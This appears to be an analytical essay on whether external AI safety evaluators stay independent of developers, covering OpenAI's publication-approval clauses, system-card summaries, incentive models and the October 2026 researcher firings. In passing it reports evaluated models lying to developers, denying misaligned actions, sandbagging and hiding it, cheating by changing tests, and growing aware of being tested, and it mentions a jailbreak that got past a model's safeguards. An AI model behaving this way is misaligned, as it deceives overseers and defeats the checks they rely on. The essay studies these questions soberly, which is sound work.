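The published work gives little direct support to the worry that an evaluator who writes papers with a developer will avoid results the developer dislikes. The researchers reported that o3 lied to its developers, that ordinary training made it much more aware of tests, and that the released version sometimes behaved worse than a snapshot with no safety training. OpenAI's own announcement includes the disappointing Chat Deception figures and Apollo's shorter one does not, which is the opposite of what one would expect if OpenAI had been trying to hide them.

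In its announcement, OpenAI calls the thirtyfold reduction "a significant win", though it also describes the remaining failures as serious. Apollo Research concludes in its own announcement that the method is not sufficient for future models. Apollo was evidently more pessimistic in public than OpenAI, even though the two co-authored the study.

However, awkward results about older models do a developer relatively little harm. OpenAI had released GPT-5 a month before the 2025 study came out, and o3 was more than a year old when the reward-seeking paper appeared in July 2026. The metagaming post mentions that more recent training runs show the same increase, but its main text doesn't name them or give figures. Similar results about a model in the week of its launch would test OpenAI's willingness to publish much more.

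Readers also cannot see which experiments the partners never ran or never published. Neither 2025 announcement states whether OpenAI paid Apollo for the work or had to approve the text. The reward-seeking paper describes each author's contribution in detail, but its acknowledgements do not mention funding or a right of review. These omissions are compatible both with a completely free collaboration and with one in which OpenAI could veto anything.

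Some evidence would help decide between them. If the partners published a list of planned experiments in advance and then reported all of them, readers could see whether anything had been left out. A contract that let OpenAI remove trade secrets but not findings would also be reassuring. The case for distortion would be much stronger if a former employee described a suppressed result, or if other groups repeatedly got worse results than Apollo from the same OpenAI models.

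Outsiders could settle the narrower question of whether the published findings are right by replicating them. So far, they have tested parts of the findings on other models. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) used a model whose developer releases snapshots from every stage of training, and gave each snapshot 444 safety prompts, eight times each. Spoken awareness of being tested was negligible while the model was learning to predict text. It rose when the model trained on example answers, many of which mentioned being tested, and fell sharply in the next stage, when the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers. It rose again, by about half on average, during the final stage of reinforcement learning.

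This supports the claim that reinforcement learning increases awareness, although the rise is far smaller than the tenfold rise during o3's training. The two figures come from different tests and use different definitions, and Bharadwaj and Kirk caution that OLMo's training is quite different from that of frontier models.

Studies summarised in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) give mixed evidence on whether awareness changes behaviour. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff inserted text into the reasoning of open models, much as OpenAI and Apollo did, and found that verbalised awareness had only a limited effect. Aranguri and Bloom found that verbalised awareness made the open model Kimi K2.5 refuse more often in a safety test. The effect may therefore depend on the model and the behaviour, since refusing a harmful request may have little in common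 with falsifying a log.

Heidari and colleagues also ran their own experiments on six open models. The models' internal activity distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones, but it hardly predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention being tested. The awareness figures in the 2025 study are based only on what the models wrote.

Højmark and colleagues also applied the reward-seeking method to open models, which makes it easier for others to try. Redwood Research had trained versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 that cheat on coding tests by changing the tests. On one measure of coding style, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 points for the ordinary gpt-oss model and 86 for the cheating one. For Kimi, the gap rose from 2 to 15 points. Because Redwood had trained the cheating models separately, this is a fairer test of the method than one using models the researchers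 had built themselves.

No outside group appears to have published a rerun of the anti-scheming training, though OpenAI has described the steps in enough detail for someone to attempt it on an open model with readable traces. OpenAI also said in 2025 that it was piloting safety tests, including the study's evaluations, with other developers. This would at least let people outside the partnership see how the evaluations work in practice.

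A rerun on an open model could show whether the method works in general, but a failure would not prove the o3 results wrong, because the models differ so much. Checking those results directly would require o3's hidden traces and permission to train it. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, a follow-up post from 2026, has a related limit. It examines how a model reasons about reward as it enters alignment training, but it has no excerpts from the environments OpenAI used for that training, so it relies on those from the anti-scheming study.

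## Confidentiality and approval clauses in testing contracts

When Apollo and OpenAI announced their 2025 study, neither said whether OpenAI had to approve the text. Two months later, OpenAI published three excerpts from its contracts with outside groups that test its models before release. Under these terms, OpenAI can stop an evaluator from publishing what it finds in an unreleased model. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so an individual evaluator may have signed different terms.

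### What the excerpts contain

Under the main excerpt, an evaluator may use its own work for research and publication if the use is non-commercial, discloses no confidential information without OpenAI's written permission, and has OpenAI's prior written approval. The approval requirement applies to "any publication or disclosure", which would include a conference talk or a private briefing as well as a paper. The clause also provides for licensing the work back to the evaluator, which suggests that OpenAI owns it in some contracts.

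The ban on commercial use could matter to Apollo, which announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a for-profit company. The excerpt does not define commercial use, so it leaves unclear whether Apollo may cite its findings when it sells its monitoring product.

The same excerpt makes OpenAI's non-public models confidential, along with their outputs and any work that the evaluator "created or discovered" by using them. A model is non-public if OpenAI has not released it by the evaluator's proposed publication date. The definition includes individual versions and snapshots, so releasing one version does not lift confidentiality from findings about another.

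A separate, broader confidentiality clause covers whatever the evaluator learns about OpenAI's business, technology or research, all of the evaluator's own work under the contract, and the terms of the contract itself. It exempts information that the evaluator already had or rightfully received from someone else, and information that becomes public through no fault of the evaluator.

Because the contract terms are confidential, an evaluator needs permission even to tell readers that OpenAI could have blocked its report. OpenAI has since relaxed this restriction for at least one partner. Under the pilot announced in November 2026, Apollo Research may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

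Under the remaining excerpt, confidentiality ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets. The excerpt also allows non-commercial research publications to include results from generally available versions without OpenAI's approval. It probably comes from a different kind of contract, because it refers to a "Researcher" and "Proprietary Information", while the other two refer to a "Supplier" and "Confidential Information". An evaluator with a supplier contract may therefore not have the two-year limit.

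None of the excerpts lets an evaluator warn a regulator on its own initiative. The researcher contract permits disclosures that a law or court order requires, but the evaluator must try to limit them and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. By contrast, OpenAI said in a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) that the confidentiality clauses in its employment agreements have exceptions for reports to regulators. The testing contracts may have a similar exception in a part that OpenAI did not publish.

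### A worked example

Suppose OpenAI gives an evaluator a snapshot on 2 March 2026. The evaluator runs the tree-planting scenario and finds that in 14 of 200 runs the agent deliberately fails its arithmetic test and hides that it did so. OpenAI retrains the model and never releases that snapshot, but the evaluator wants to publish the finding.

Under the supplier contract, the snapshot remains non-public whatever date the evaluator proposes, so the finding stays confidential indefinitely. The evaluator can publish only if OpenAI agrees in writing. The contract excerpts set no deadline for OpenAI's answer, do not require it to give reasons, and provide no appeal. If OpenAI described the finding in a system card, the finding would no longer be confidential, but the evaluator would still need approval to publish its own account of the work.

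Under the researcher contract, the evaluator could publish any information that is not a trade secret from about 2 March 2028. OpenAI would find it hard to defend a rate of 7 per cent as a trade secret, because a competitor could do little by knowing that a discarded snapshot sometimes failed on purpose. It would have a better case for the raw reasoning traces, which can reveal how it trains its models. The evaluator might then be able to publish the rate but not its best evidence that the failures were deliberate.

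Two years is a long time to restrict this kind of finding. A result about an o1 snapshot from October 2024 would have stayed restricted until October 2026, a month after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. It would be useful to researchers studying how deception develops, but too late to affect anyone's decision about using o1.

Suppose instead that on 1 April OpenAI releases the exact version the evaluator tested, and the evaluator proposes to publish on 15 April. The model is now public, so a researcher could probably publish straight away. A supplier would still need written approval, because that requirement applies to all of its work under the contract. OpenAI similarly said in its survey answer that it treats results from the pre-release period as confidential, and that evaluators can publish without approval only if they run their tests independently on the released model.

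In practice, OpenAI often releases a later version than the one evaluators tested. The table shows how the clauses apply in each case.

| Version tested before release | Supplier contract | Researcher contract |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot that OpenAI never releases | Needs approval, with no end date in the excerpts | Needs approval for two years, or longer for trade secrets |
| Early snapshot of a model that OpenAI releases in a later version | Needs approval, with no end date in the excerpts | Needs approval for two years, or longer for trade secrets |
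| Exact version that OpenAI then releases | Still needs approval | Probably free to publish after release |

An evaluator that finds misbehavior in an early snapshot can repeat the test on the released model and publish that result instead. This works well if the released model still misbehaves. If it doesn't, the evaluator cannot tell the public that the snapshot did. The evaluator also loses any special access it had before release, such as access to raw reasoning traces. If Anthropic had used similar terms and refused permission, Apollo could have published its results for the released Claude Opus 4 but not the comparison with the early snapshot.

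### How OpenAI has used its right of approval

As written, the publication clause would let OpenAI reject a report merely because it was embarrassing. OpenAI describes a narrower purpose of checking publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, though some decline, and it states that payment never depends on the results. That promise removes one way of influencing a finding, but OpenAI may still refuse a fully paid evaluator permission to publish.

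Factual accuracy is also not always a clear-cut standard. OpenAI can check an evaluator's claim that a model failed a test 14 times. But if the evaluator writes that the model failed deliberately, OpenAI might sincerely believe that the model was confused, and correcting the supposed error would change the main conclusion.

METR has given the fullest public account of how the review works in practice. Its report on GPT-5 included a note on independence, and OpenAI quoted one sentence of that note in its answers to the Future of Life Institute: "We did not make changes to conclusions, takeaways or tone ..."

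In its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR said that "OpenAI's comms and legal team required review and approval of this post". METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review was to check for confidential material, not to approve conclusions about safety. However, METR acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have stopped it from publishing any conclusion about risk that it had based on confidential material. It therefore warned readers not to treat its evaluation as robust formal oversight.

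METR wrote that it could freely publish any part of the evaluation that depended only on access that had since become public, which is more than the supplier excerpt allows. METR may have a different contract, especially since it does not take payment, or OpenAI may apply the clause less strictly than it is written. An informal understanding works only while both sides want it to, and a new legal team or a more damaging finding could strain it.

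The known redactions to the GPT-5 report are modest. The ones Sato listed are checklist details, trace extracts, and some context about the interim report that METR gave OpenAI on 1 August 2025. Protecting trade secrets could fairly easily explain the first two. The reason for removing the context is less obvious, and that context might have helped readers understand what OpenAI knew six days before it released the model.

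OpenAI has also approved unflattering findings. In June 2026, under a nearly identical note, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any public model it had tested with the same agent software. It also mentioned the attempts at concealment that OpenAI had told it about, the kind of material OpenAI could have kept out.

METR's notes appear in posts that OpenAI had to approve, so they are not fully independent evidence about the review. Still, OpenAI allowed METR to tell readers about the veto and to warn them not to rely on METR for formal oversight. A company trying to hide its influence would probably have removed that passage first. The evidence supports METR's account of its own reports, but it does not show how OpenAI treats less established evaluators.

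Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) relays a Reuters report that both companies tried to control what independent auditors could publish, in negotiations that lasted until October 2026. OpenAI defended cuts as a way to protect confidential information, and Anthropic acknowledged approving reports from new evaluators. The article gives no example of either company using this control to suppress a finding.

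### System cards compared with evaluators' own reports

Findings usually reach the public through a summary in the developer's system card, a report by the evaluator, or both. OpenAI has the final say over its system cards. It told the Future of Life Institute that some passages are excerpts agreed with the evaluator and others are its own summaries, which it shows to the evaluator before release to check the facts. In its own report, an evaluator can go into more detail and choose what to emphasize, subject to OpenAI's approval.

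Apollo's work on o1 appeared in December 2024 in both its own report and OpenAI's system card. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod*, a podcast episode from that week, Apollo's report was 70 pages long and OpenAI's entire card was 42. About two pages of the card cover Apollo's work.

Those two pages included results that reflected badly on o1. According to OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), o1 manipulated data to serve its own goal in 19 per cent of runs when Apollo told it to pursue that goal strongly, and in 6 per cent without that instruction. When Apollo confronted the model about its misaligned actions, it denied them or made up explanations 99 per cent of the time. This is worse than the figure of more than 85 per cent in Apollo's own paper, though the two probably count different sets of questions. The card also disclosed that Apollo had no access to o1's hidden reasoning,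 and included Apollo's advice to monitor reasoning for scheming when models do high-stakes work such as automated AI research.

The card did leave out some context. Apollo's paper covered six frontier models and found that several could scheme, but the card's table compares o1 only with two earlier OpenAI models. Leaving out the others did not make o1 look better. If anything, it could have led readers to think that only OpenAI's models could scheme.

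The differences in emphasis are clearer for METR's work on GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists four conclusions, all reassuring, including that the model was unlikely to be able to survive and spread on its own. It mentions cheating only as one of the topics in METR's full report. METR's *Progress Report* (2025), in a one-page overview of the same work, highlights that automated monitoring "detected many cases of the model cheating". The card's section on METR also omits the note on independence, so someone who read only the card would not learn that OpenAI had the right to block METR's conclusions.

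OpenAI did include a serious criticism of its own process from METR, which pointed out that if it had found a significant risk, the best time to act would have passed before METR received access.

The GPT-5 system card begins its account of Apollo's tests with an improvement over o3, from deceptive behaviour in 8 per cent of runs to about 4 per cent. Apollo's list of its system-card work has one sentence on GPT-5, which mentions that the model behaves deceptively in some scenarios and regularly reasons about the purpose of evaluations, but not that it did better than o3. Both accounts are accurate, and the card also includes Apollo's less favourable findings, including a 28 per cent rate for a helpful-only version.

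OpenAI also added its own evidence to the section on Apollo's results, reminding readers that its monitor had flagged deception in only about 2.1 per cent of GPT-5's responses in a set of representative conversations. The figure is useful context, and OpenAI labelled it as its own, but including it there makes it harder to distinguish the evaluator's judgement from the developer's.

These comparisons show that OpenAI's summaries have a more favourable emphasis than some of the evaluators' own accounts, but not that the summaries contradict those accounts. Because OpenAI reviewed Apollo's o1 report and METR's GPT-5 report before publication, the comparisons cannot reveal anything it may have removed from both the reports and its summaries. When an evaluator publishes nothing of its own, outsiders cannot make such a comparison.

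### Other developers and government institutes

Much less is public about other companies' terms. The main source for late 2025 is the same Future of Life Institute survey, in which companies chose from a list of publication arrangements.

| Developer | Reported arrangement |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Evaluators may publish after company review and possible redaction; Anthropic also publishes its own summary |
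| Google DeepMind | Google publishes its own high-level summary and has the final say over it |
| xAI | Evaluators may publish after company review and possible redaction |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | Evaluators may publish without approval after the model's release |
| Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba | No answer |

These are short survey answers, with no contract text to support them. In its answer, Anthropic does not say what it may redact, how long a review can take, or what happens if the two sides disagree. Apollo had Anthropic's permission to publish its comparison of the Claude Opus 4 versions, which is consistent with the answer but does not resolve those questions.

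Google's reported terms give evaluators the least control. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that the outside groups that tested Gemini 2.5 Pro chose their own methods, then gave their analyses and raw data to Google, whose staff rated the severity of the problems and wrote the reports. Google did not name the groups in its technical report, so readers of that report cannot ask a particular evaluator whether Google described its findings fairly. Google does mention Apollo as one of the groups in its survey answer. It did not select any of the survey options under which evaluators publish their own findings, though it may allow this in individual cases.

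Z.ai's terms look the most open, but the one evaluator it named belongs to a Chinese government ministry, so not needing the company's approval does not make that evaluator fully independent. In an earlier round of the survey, the company, listed as Zhipu AI, also reported that it had committed to reproducing an independently written report in its model card without redactions. In the December edition, no company selected that option.

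Despite Meta's silence in the survey, at least one evaluator has published findings about its models. In May 2026, Apollo Research reported that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo had observed. The terms of Apollo's work are not public.

Developers have not agreed on a common standard either. In a report, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers, lists independent judgement among the features of a good outside assessment and expects assessors to comply with confidentiality agreements. The report includes no right to publish, and it leaves to future work the question of how to share findings while protecting proprietary information.

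The publication terms of the government institutes are not public either. OpenAI gave the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation early access to GPT-5 under what it called a "newly signed, updated agreement", which covered tests before and after release. The GPT-5 system card does not specify who may publish the results, but it reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak that evaded every layer of the model's safeguards, and that OpenAI was still fixing this vulnerability when it released the model.

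The UK institute also publishes its own research, including work with a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, so it can publish some findings about unreleased versions. It is unknown whether Anthropic could have blocked that report. Governments may themselves choose to withhold findings, since details of how to misuse a model for cyberattacks or biological weapons could be dangerous. Without seeing the agreements, an outsider cannot tell whether a result is missing because the institute withheld it for security reasons, the company refused, or the test never took place.

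## Whether dependence makes evaluators less willing to publish

An approval clause lets a developer block a report that an evaluator has already written. An evaluator that hopes to test the developer's next model could also drop or soften a damaging finding before anyone at the company reads it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) cites Meredith Whittaker's argument that researchers who rely on the industry's resources feel an implicit pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardize their future access. Such pressure leaves little evidence, so the best measurements of it come from other industries.

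### When an evaluator would stay silent

Suppose an evaluator has a damaging finding. Let *b* be what publishing it is worth to the evaluator, including the good it expects the warning to do. Let *p* be the chance, as the evaluator sees it, that publishing will cost it access to the developer's future models, and *V* the value of that access. The evaluator publishes if

*b* > *p* × *V*

To illustrate with invented numbers, let *b* be 1 and *V* be 20. If the evaluator sees a 2 per cent chance of losing access, its expected loss is 0.4, which is less than *b*, so it publishes. At 10 per cent the expected loss is 2, and it stays silent. The threshold is 5 per cent, which is *b*/*V*.

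This can happen without anyone threatening the evaluator. The chance *p* is only the evaluator's guess, and it might rise because another group lost its access without explanation. A developer that would never punish criticism can therefore still receive less of it. The evaluator can't easily check its guess without publishing and waiting to see what happens.

Deeper access gives an evaluator more to lose. If it used to get a few days with each model and now gets months inside the company, *V* might double to 40, and a 3 per cent chance of losing access would then be enough to deter it from publishing.

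Dependence affects the most serious findings least. If *p* is 10 per cent and *V* is 20, the evaluator publishes any finding worth more than 2 and withholds the rest. So a group that would certainly warn the public of an imminent catastrophe might still withhold a moderately embarrassing result.

Evaluators can also soften a report instead of withholding it. Suppose a blunt report is worth 1 and carries a 10 per cent chance of losing access, while a softer report of the same finding is worth 0.6 and carries a 2 per cent chance. If *V*, the value of keeping access, is 20, the blunt report has a net value of −1, silence 0, and the soft report 0.2. The evaluator publishes the soft version, and outsiders see a group that reports bad news. If dependence distorts evaluators' work, it probably does so more often through emphasis than through silence.

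However, evaluators also have a reputational reason to publish, because donors, recruits and journalists value an evaluator they believe would report bad news. If publishing adds a further 1.5 to the evaluator's standing, the total benefit is 2.5, and it publishes even at a 10 per cent risk. Developers also have some reason to tolerate criticism, since an endorsement from a group that never criticises anyone is worth little to them. Cutting off an evaluator just after a critical report would also draw attention to the report.

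Technology companies sometimes cut off critics. *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* (Marcus and Southen, 2024) describes how the image-generation company Midjourney banned Southen after he published examples of its model imitating film scenes, then banned him again when he opened a new account. Southen was an ordinary subscriber, so the case doesn't show how a frontier developer would treat an evaluator it had invited.

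### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experiment on auditors' independence took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where many factories had to submit yearly pollution audits and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Working with the state's environmental regulator for two years, they randomly moved 233 of 473 factories to a new system that differed in four ways:

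- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central pool paid each auditor a fixed fee.
- Technicians measured the pollution again at a random sample of factories, soon after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter, but the repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Auditors had reported many factories as just under the limit when their emissions were well above it.

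Auditors in the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more truthful in the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Factories in the new system then reduced their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, presumably because they could no longer count on a favourable report.

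This is strong evidence that the terms of an auditor's work affect what the auditor reports. It is weaker evidence about the effect of dependence alone, because the new system also checked auditors' readings and later rewarded accuracy. Auditors who expect someone to repeat their measurements have a reason to report truthfully no matter who pays them.

AI evaluation resembles the old Gujarat system in the most important respect, which is that the company being assessed chooses its assessor and can choose a different one next time. But many auditors in Gujarat competed for routine work, while only a handful of groups can test frontier models for scheming, so a developer that drops Apollo or METR can't easily find a replacement of similar standing. Evaluators' staff also tend to take the job because they worry about AI, which raises *b*.

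Other differences make AI evaluation more vulnerable. A second technician can measure the same chimney a week later, but an outsider usually can't retest an unreleased snapshot. A pollution reading is also a single number with a legal limit, so an auditor who wanted to please a factory had to report a false number. An AI evaluator could please a developer without writing anything false, for instance by running fewer follow-up experiments or calling a worrying transcript ambiguous.

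### Bond ratings and who pays for them

Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Until about 1970, investors paid the large American agencies for this information. Moody's then began charging the companies whose bonds it rated, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. So for a few years, issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P for ratings of the same bonds.

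In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) used this gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of 797 corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While S&P still charged investors, its ratings were lower on average than Moody's ratings of the same bonds. After S&P began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase was concentrated in bonds of lower credit quality and bonds whose issuers could be expected to pay higher fees.

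Using Moody's as a benchmark rules out many other explanations, such as a change in the economy, which should have affected both agencies' ratings. The pattern also fits the inequality above, since S&P became more generous where it had more fee income to gain. Still, the study covers one change at one company, and the change was not randomly assigned. The study shows that ratings rose but doesn't establish whether the higher ratings were wrong.

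Credit rating agencies most closely resemble AI evaluators that accept fees. METR refuses them, so the comparison applies less directly to it. Access can serve some of the same purposes as a fee, though, because a group that could no longer test frontier models would struggle to attract donors and staff. Investors can eventually compare credit ratings with actual defaults, but an evaluator that underestimates a model's tendency to deceive may never face such a clear test, so it risks less of its reputation by being lenient.

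The Gujarat auditors and the S&P analysts were professionals, so professional pride alone may not protect an evaluator's independence. However, neither study involves an evaluator that works for free and fears losing access.

### Payment, products and staff

Apollo, unlike METR, considers payment from developers fair. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published in November 2026, takes a position close to METR's. Neither Transluce nor its staff will accept payment for the six-week project, but OpenAI will pay for computing and provide devices and a temporary workspace.

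Refusing a fee removes the problem that the bond-rating study measured, but the evaluator still depends on the developer for other resources. Adan and colleagues separate resources that a provider can take back from those it cannot. They count a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for the period it covers, but credits from an AI provider as only partly so. By that measure, an angry developer could withdraw resources METR needs for its experiments, but not the money that pays its salaries.

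Adan and colleagues studied 12 AI evaluation projects in Africa. Projects that designed their own tests but did not control the infrastructure had at most partial independence. This result is partly true by definition, because they define independence partly as the ability to publish and continue without a provider's consent. The study identifies which projects are open to pressure, but doesn't show whether any have given in to it.

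In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue that the developer controls the terms both when it invites an unpaid evaluator and when it commissions a paid one. The unpaid evaluator may still face limits on what it reports, and the paid one may have a conflict of interest. They also note that Anthropic has partnered with the consultancy Accenture to create an evaluation practice. A large consultancy needs any single evaluation contract less than a small laboratory does, but it may have much more business to lose if it offends an AI company.

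Evaluators' products also create conflicts of interest. Apollo Research's monitoring tool, Watcher, works with coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, so Apollo has commercial as well as scientific reasons to stay on good terms with both. It advertises Watcher on the page that announces its pilot inside OpenAI. But this conflict can also encourage Apollo to publish alarming findings, because reports of misbehaving agents help sell a tool that monitors them. Publicity about agents' failures could also attract users to Docent, Transluce's product for analysing how AI agents behave.

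Philanthropic funding has a similar effect. Donors who give because they fear AI may be more impressed by a worrying result than by a reassuring one. An evaluator with no ties to developers would therefore still have incentives, though they would at least differ from the developers' own.

Staff move between evaluators and developers in both directions. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the independent director on Apollo's board, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, published in July 2025, listed Tomek Korbak, then at the UK AI Security Institute, and Mikita Balesni, then at Apollo, as its first two authors. Both later worked at OpenAI.

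Evaluators who used to work for developers know which questions to ask, and evaluators who join developers can argue for outside access from within. But someone who hopes to work for a developer may be gentle with it, in which case *V* includes a future salary as well as the organisation's access. In such a small field, evaluators may also have to criticise the work of former colleagues.

Written policies address part of this problem. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets rules for evaluators who work inside the company, including conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which normally make people wait before moving between evaluator and developer. Transluce has its own independence and transparency policy and has promised to report which of its access requests OpenAI declines. That promise is more useful than a general statement of principle because it would reveal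 at least one form of retaliation, though the access would remain just as valuable to Transluce.

### What evaluators have published anyway

Evaluators that depend on developers have often published findings unfavorable to those developers. The table lists five well-documented cases and the work each evaluator later did with the same company.

| Unfavourable publication | Later work with the same developer |
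|---|---|
| May 2025: Apollo's advice against deploying an early Claude Opus 4 snapshot | Apollo tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 |
| September 2025: Apollo and OpenAI's study showing that o3 sometimes lied to its developers | Apollo tested GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026 |
| November 2025: METR's warning that OpenAI could have blocked its conclusions on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, with raw reasoning traces, in June 2026 |
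| June 2026: METR's report that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model tested with the same software | METR investigated the Hugging Face attack for a report in August 2026 |
| August 2026: METR and Redwood Research's account of the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI named METR as an embedded assessor in November 2026 |

Other cases fit the same pattern. Apollo declined to give Anthropic the formal assessment it had sought of Claude Opus 4.6. EconoTimes reported that Apollo complained publicly in December 2026 that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, which was still under way. METR has also published reviews of two Anthropic reports on sabotage risk, and a summary of its recommendations for OpenAI's experiments on the open model gpt-oss, with OpenAI's response.

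These cases are good evidence that dependent evaluators don't publish only what developers like. They also suggest that *p* is not very high, since all five evaluations in the table led to further work. But five cases are too few to show that it is low. If publishing a damaging finding carried a 45 per cent chance of losing access, an evaluator would still keep its access through five such publications about one time in 20. Showing with the same confidence that the risk is below the 5 per cent threshold in the earlier illustration would take 59 cases without a loss.

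The cases are not a random sample, because evaluators are most likely to publish when they expect the developer to take it well. The risk to their access may have been higher in the cases they chose not to publish. A developer can also reduce access without ending it. Four months after its advice on Opus 4, Apollo had less than a week with Sonnet 4.5. The short window probably had more to do with Anthropic's release schedule than with Apollo's advice, but an outsider can't be sure.

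Some evaluators have lost access, including the UK AI Security Institute, which did not get Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. The institute had published both favourable and unfavourable results on Claude models. Calling the loss of access retaliation would be unfair without evidence of Anthropic's motive, but other evaluators may still consider it when they estimate the risk of publishing.

### Why published findings cannot reveal withheld ones

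An evaluator that has published eight damaging findings may have had only those eight, or it may have had 20 and withheld 12. The published reports look the same in both cases. If evaluators mainly withhold moderate findings, an evaluator could publish a long series of severe ones and still be withholding many others.

Softened findings are almost as hard to detect as unpublished ones. A reader of a cautious report can't tell whether the evaluator was uncertain about the evidence or worried about their relationship with the developer. The evaluator may not know either, because someone with a reason to doubt a finding can usually think of another experiment to run before publishing it.

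Private reporting can also lower *b*, because an evaluator that has already told the developer about a problem may see less need to tell the public. In the pilot for its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies. The companies could then decide which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control over the public version. These terms protect METR's conclusions better than a general right of approval would.

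Duflo and colleagues could expose false pollution readings in Gujarat only because they took the measurements again. The nearest equivalent would be for an evaluator with guaranteed access to repeat the tests of an evaluator that needs the developer's goodwill, using the same model version and scenarios, and compare their conclusions. A government institute could do this if it had a legal right to test models.

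A rougher comparison is possible within METR's work. METR needed no company's permission to test the DeepSeek and Qwen models, so it had no access to lose by criticising them. If it were harsher about those models than about others with similar results, that would suggest dependence affects its tone. But there are only three such reports, and the models differ from OpenAI's and Anthropic's in many ways, so the comparison could reveal only a very large effect.

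Unredacted reports could help with problems that arise after an evaluator has written up a finding. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, whose members could compare them with the public version. The committee would not learn about a finding that Transluce had decided not to pursue, but Transluce has less reason to drop one if it can show sensitive evidence to people who can act on it.

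### The October 2026 firings

Evaluators also rely on developers' employees, who explain how systems work and point out where to look. In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal broke the news on 1 October. The newspaper reported that the three had allegedly passed confidential material to an outside AI safety organisation (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*).

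Two of the three had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) described Korbak as the technical point of contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate independently. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

OpenAI said the three employees had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. On 9 October it called their conduct a "significant breach of trust" and said the decision to fire them had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. In an internal memo that OpenAI gave to reporters, a research leader praised their work and denied retaliation. OpenAI told NPR, for *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), that each had violated policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.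 It did not name the policies or describe the information.

The researchers gave a very different account in a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, which they published on 8 October. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) summarises it. OpenAI was still working out its rules for the investigation, and Korbak believed that its policies and norms allowed his close communication with outside evaluators. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI reasoning readable. According to the letter, he had the support of executives and board members, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. All three denied leaking information to the press about how hard OpenAI's newest models were to monitor.

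Each also described the reason OpenAI had given them. Korbak said he was told, with nothing in writing, that it was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI had fired her for opening an executive's email. She said she had been given access to the inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove her access, but nobody had. When she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she said, she told the executive within minutes.

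Later in the month, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported that OpenAI suspected the three researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert through the messaging app Signal. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, identified the expert as Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research and a co-author of its report with METR on the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that their chats with Greenblatt were set to delete messages automatically.

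A company looking for a leak will find deleted messages suspicious, but many people who work on sensitive subjects routinely set their messages to delete automatically. The deleted messages also make the dispute harder to settle, because they may have contained the best evidence for either side. Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a communication rule without revealing any secrets, and the company can enforce that rule more strictly against people whose outside contacts it dislikes.

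Several facts that would help to decide between the accounts remain unestablished:

- what information the researchers shared, and whether it was confidential
- which policies they broke, and whether OpenAI has treated similar conduct by other employees in the same way
- whether Korbak's and Balesni's contact with evaluators was a reason for firing them, as both say OpenAI told them

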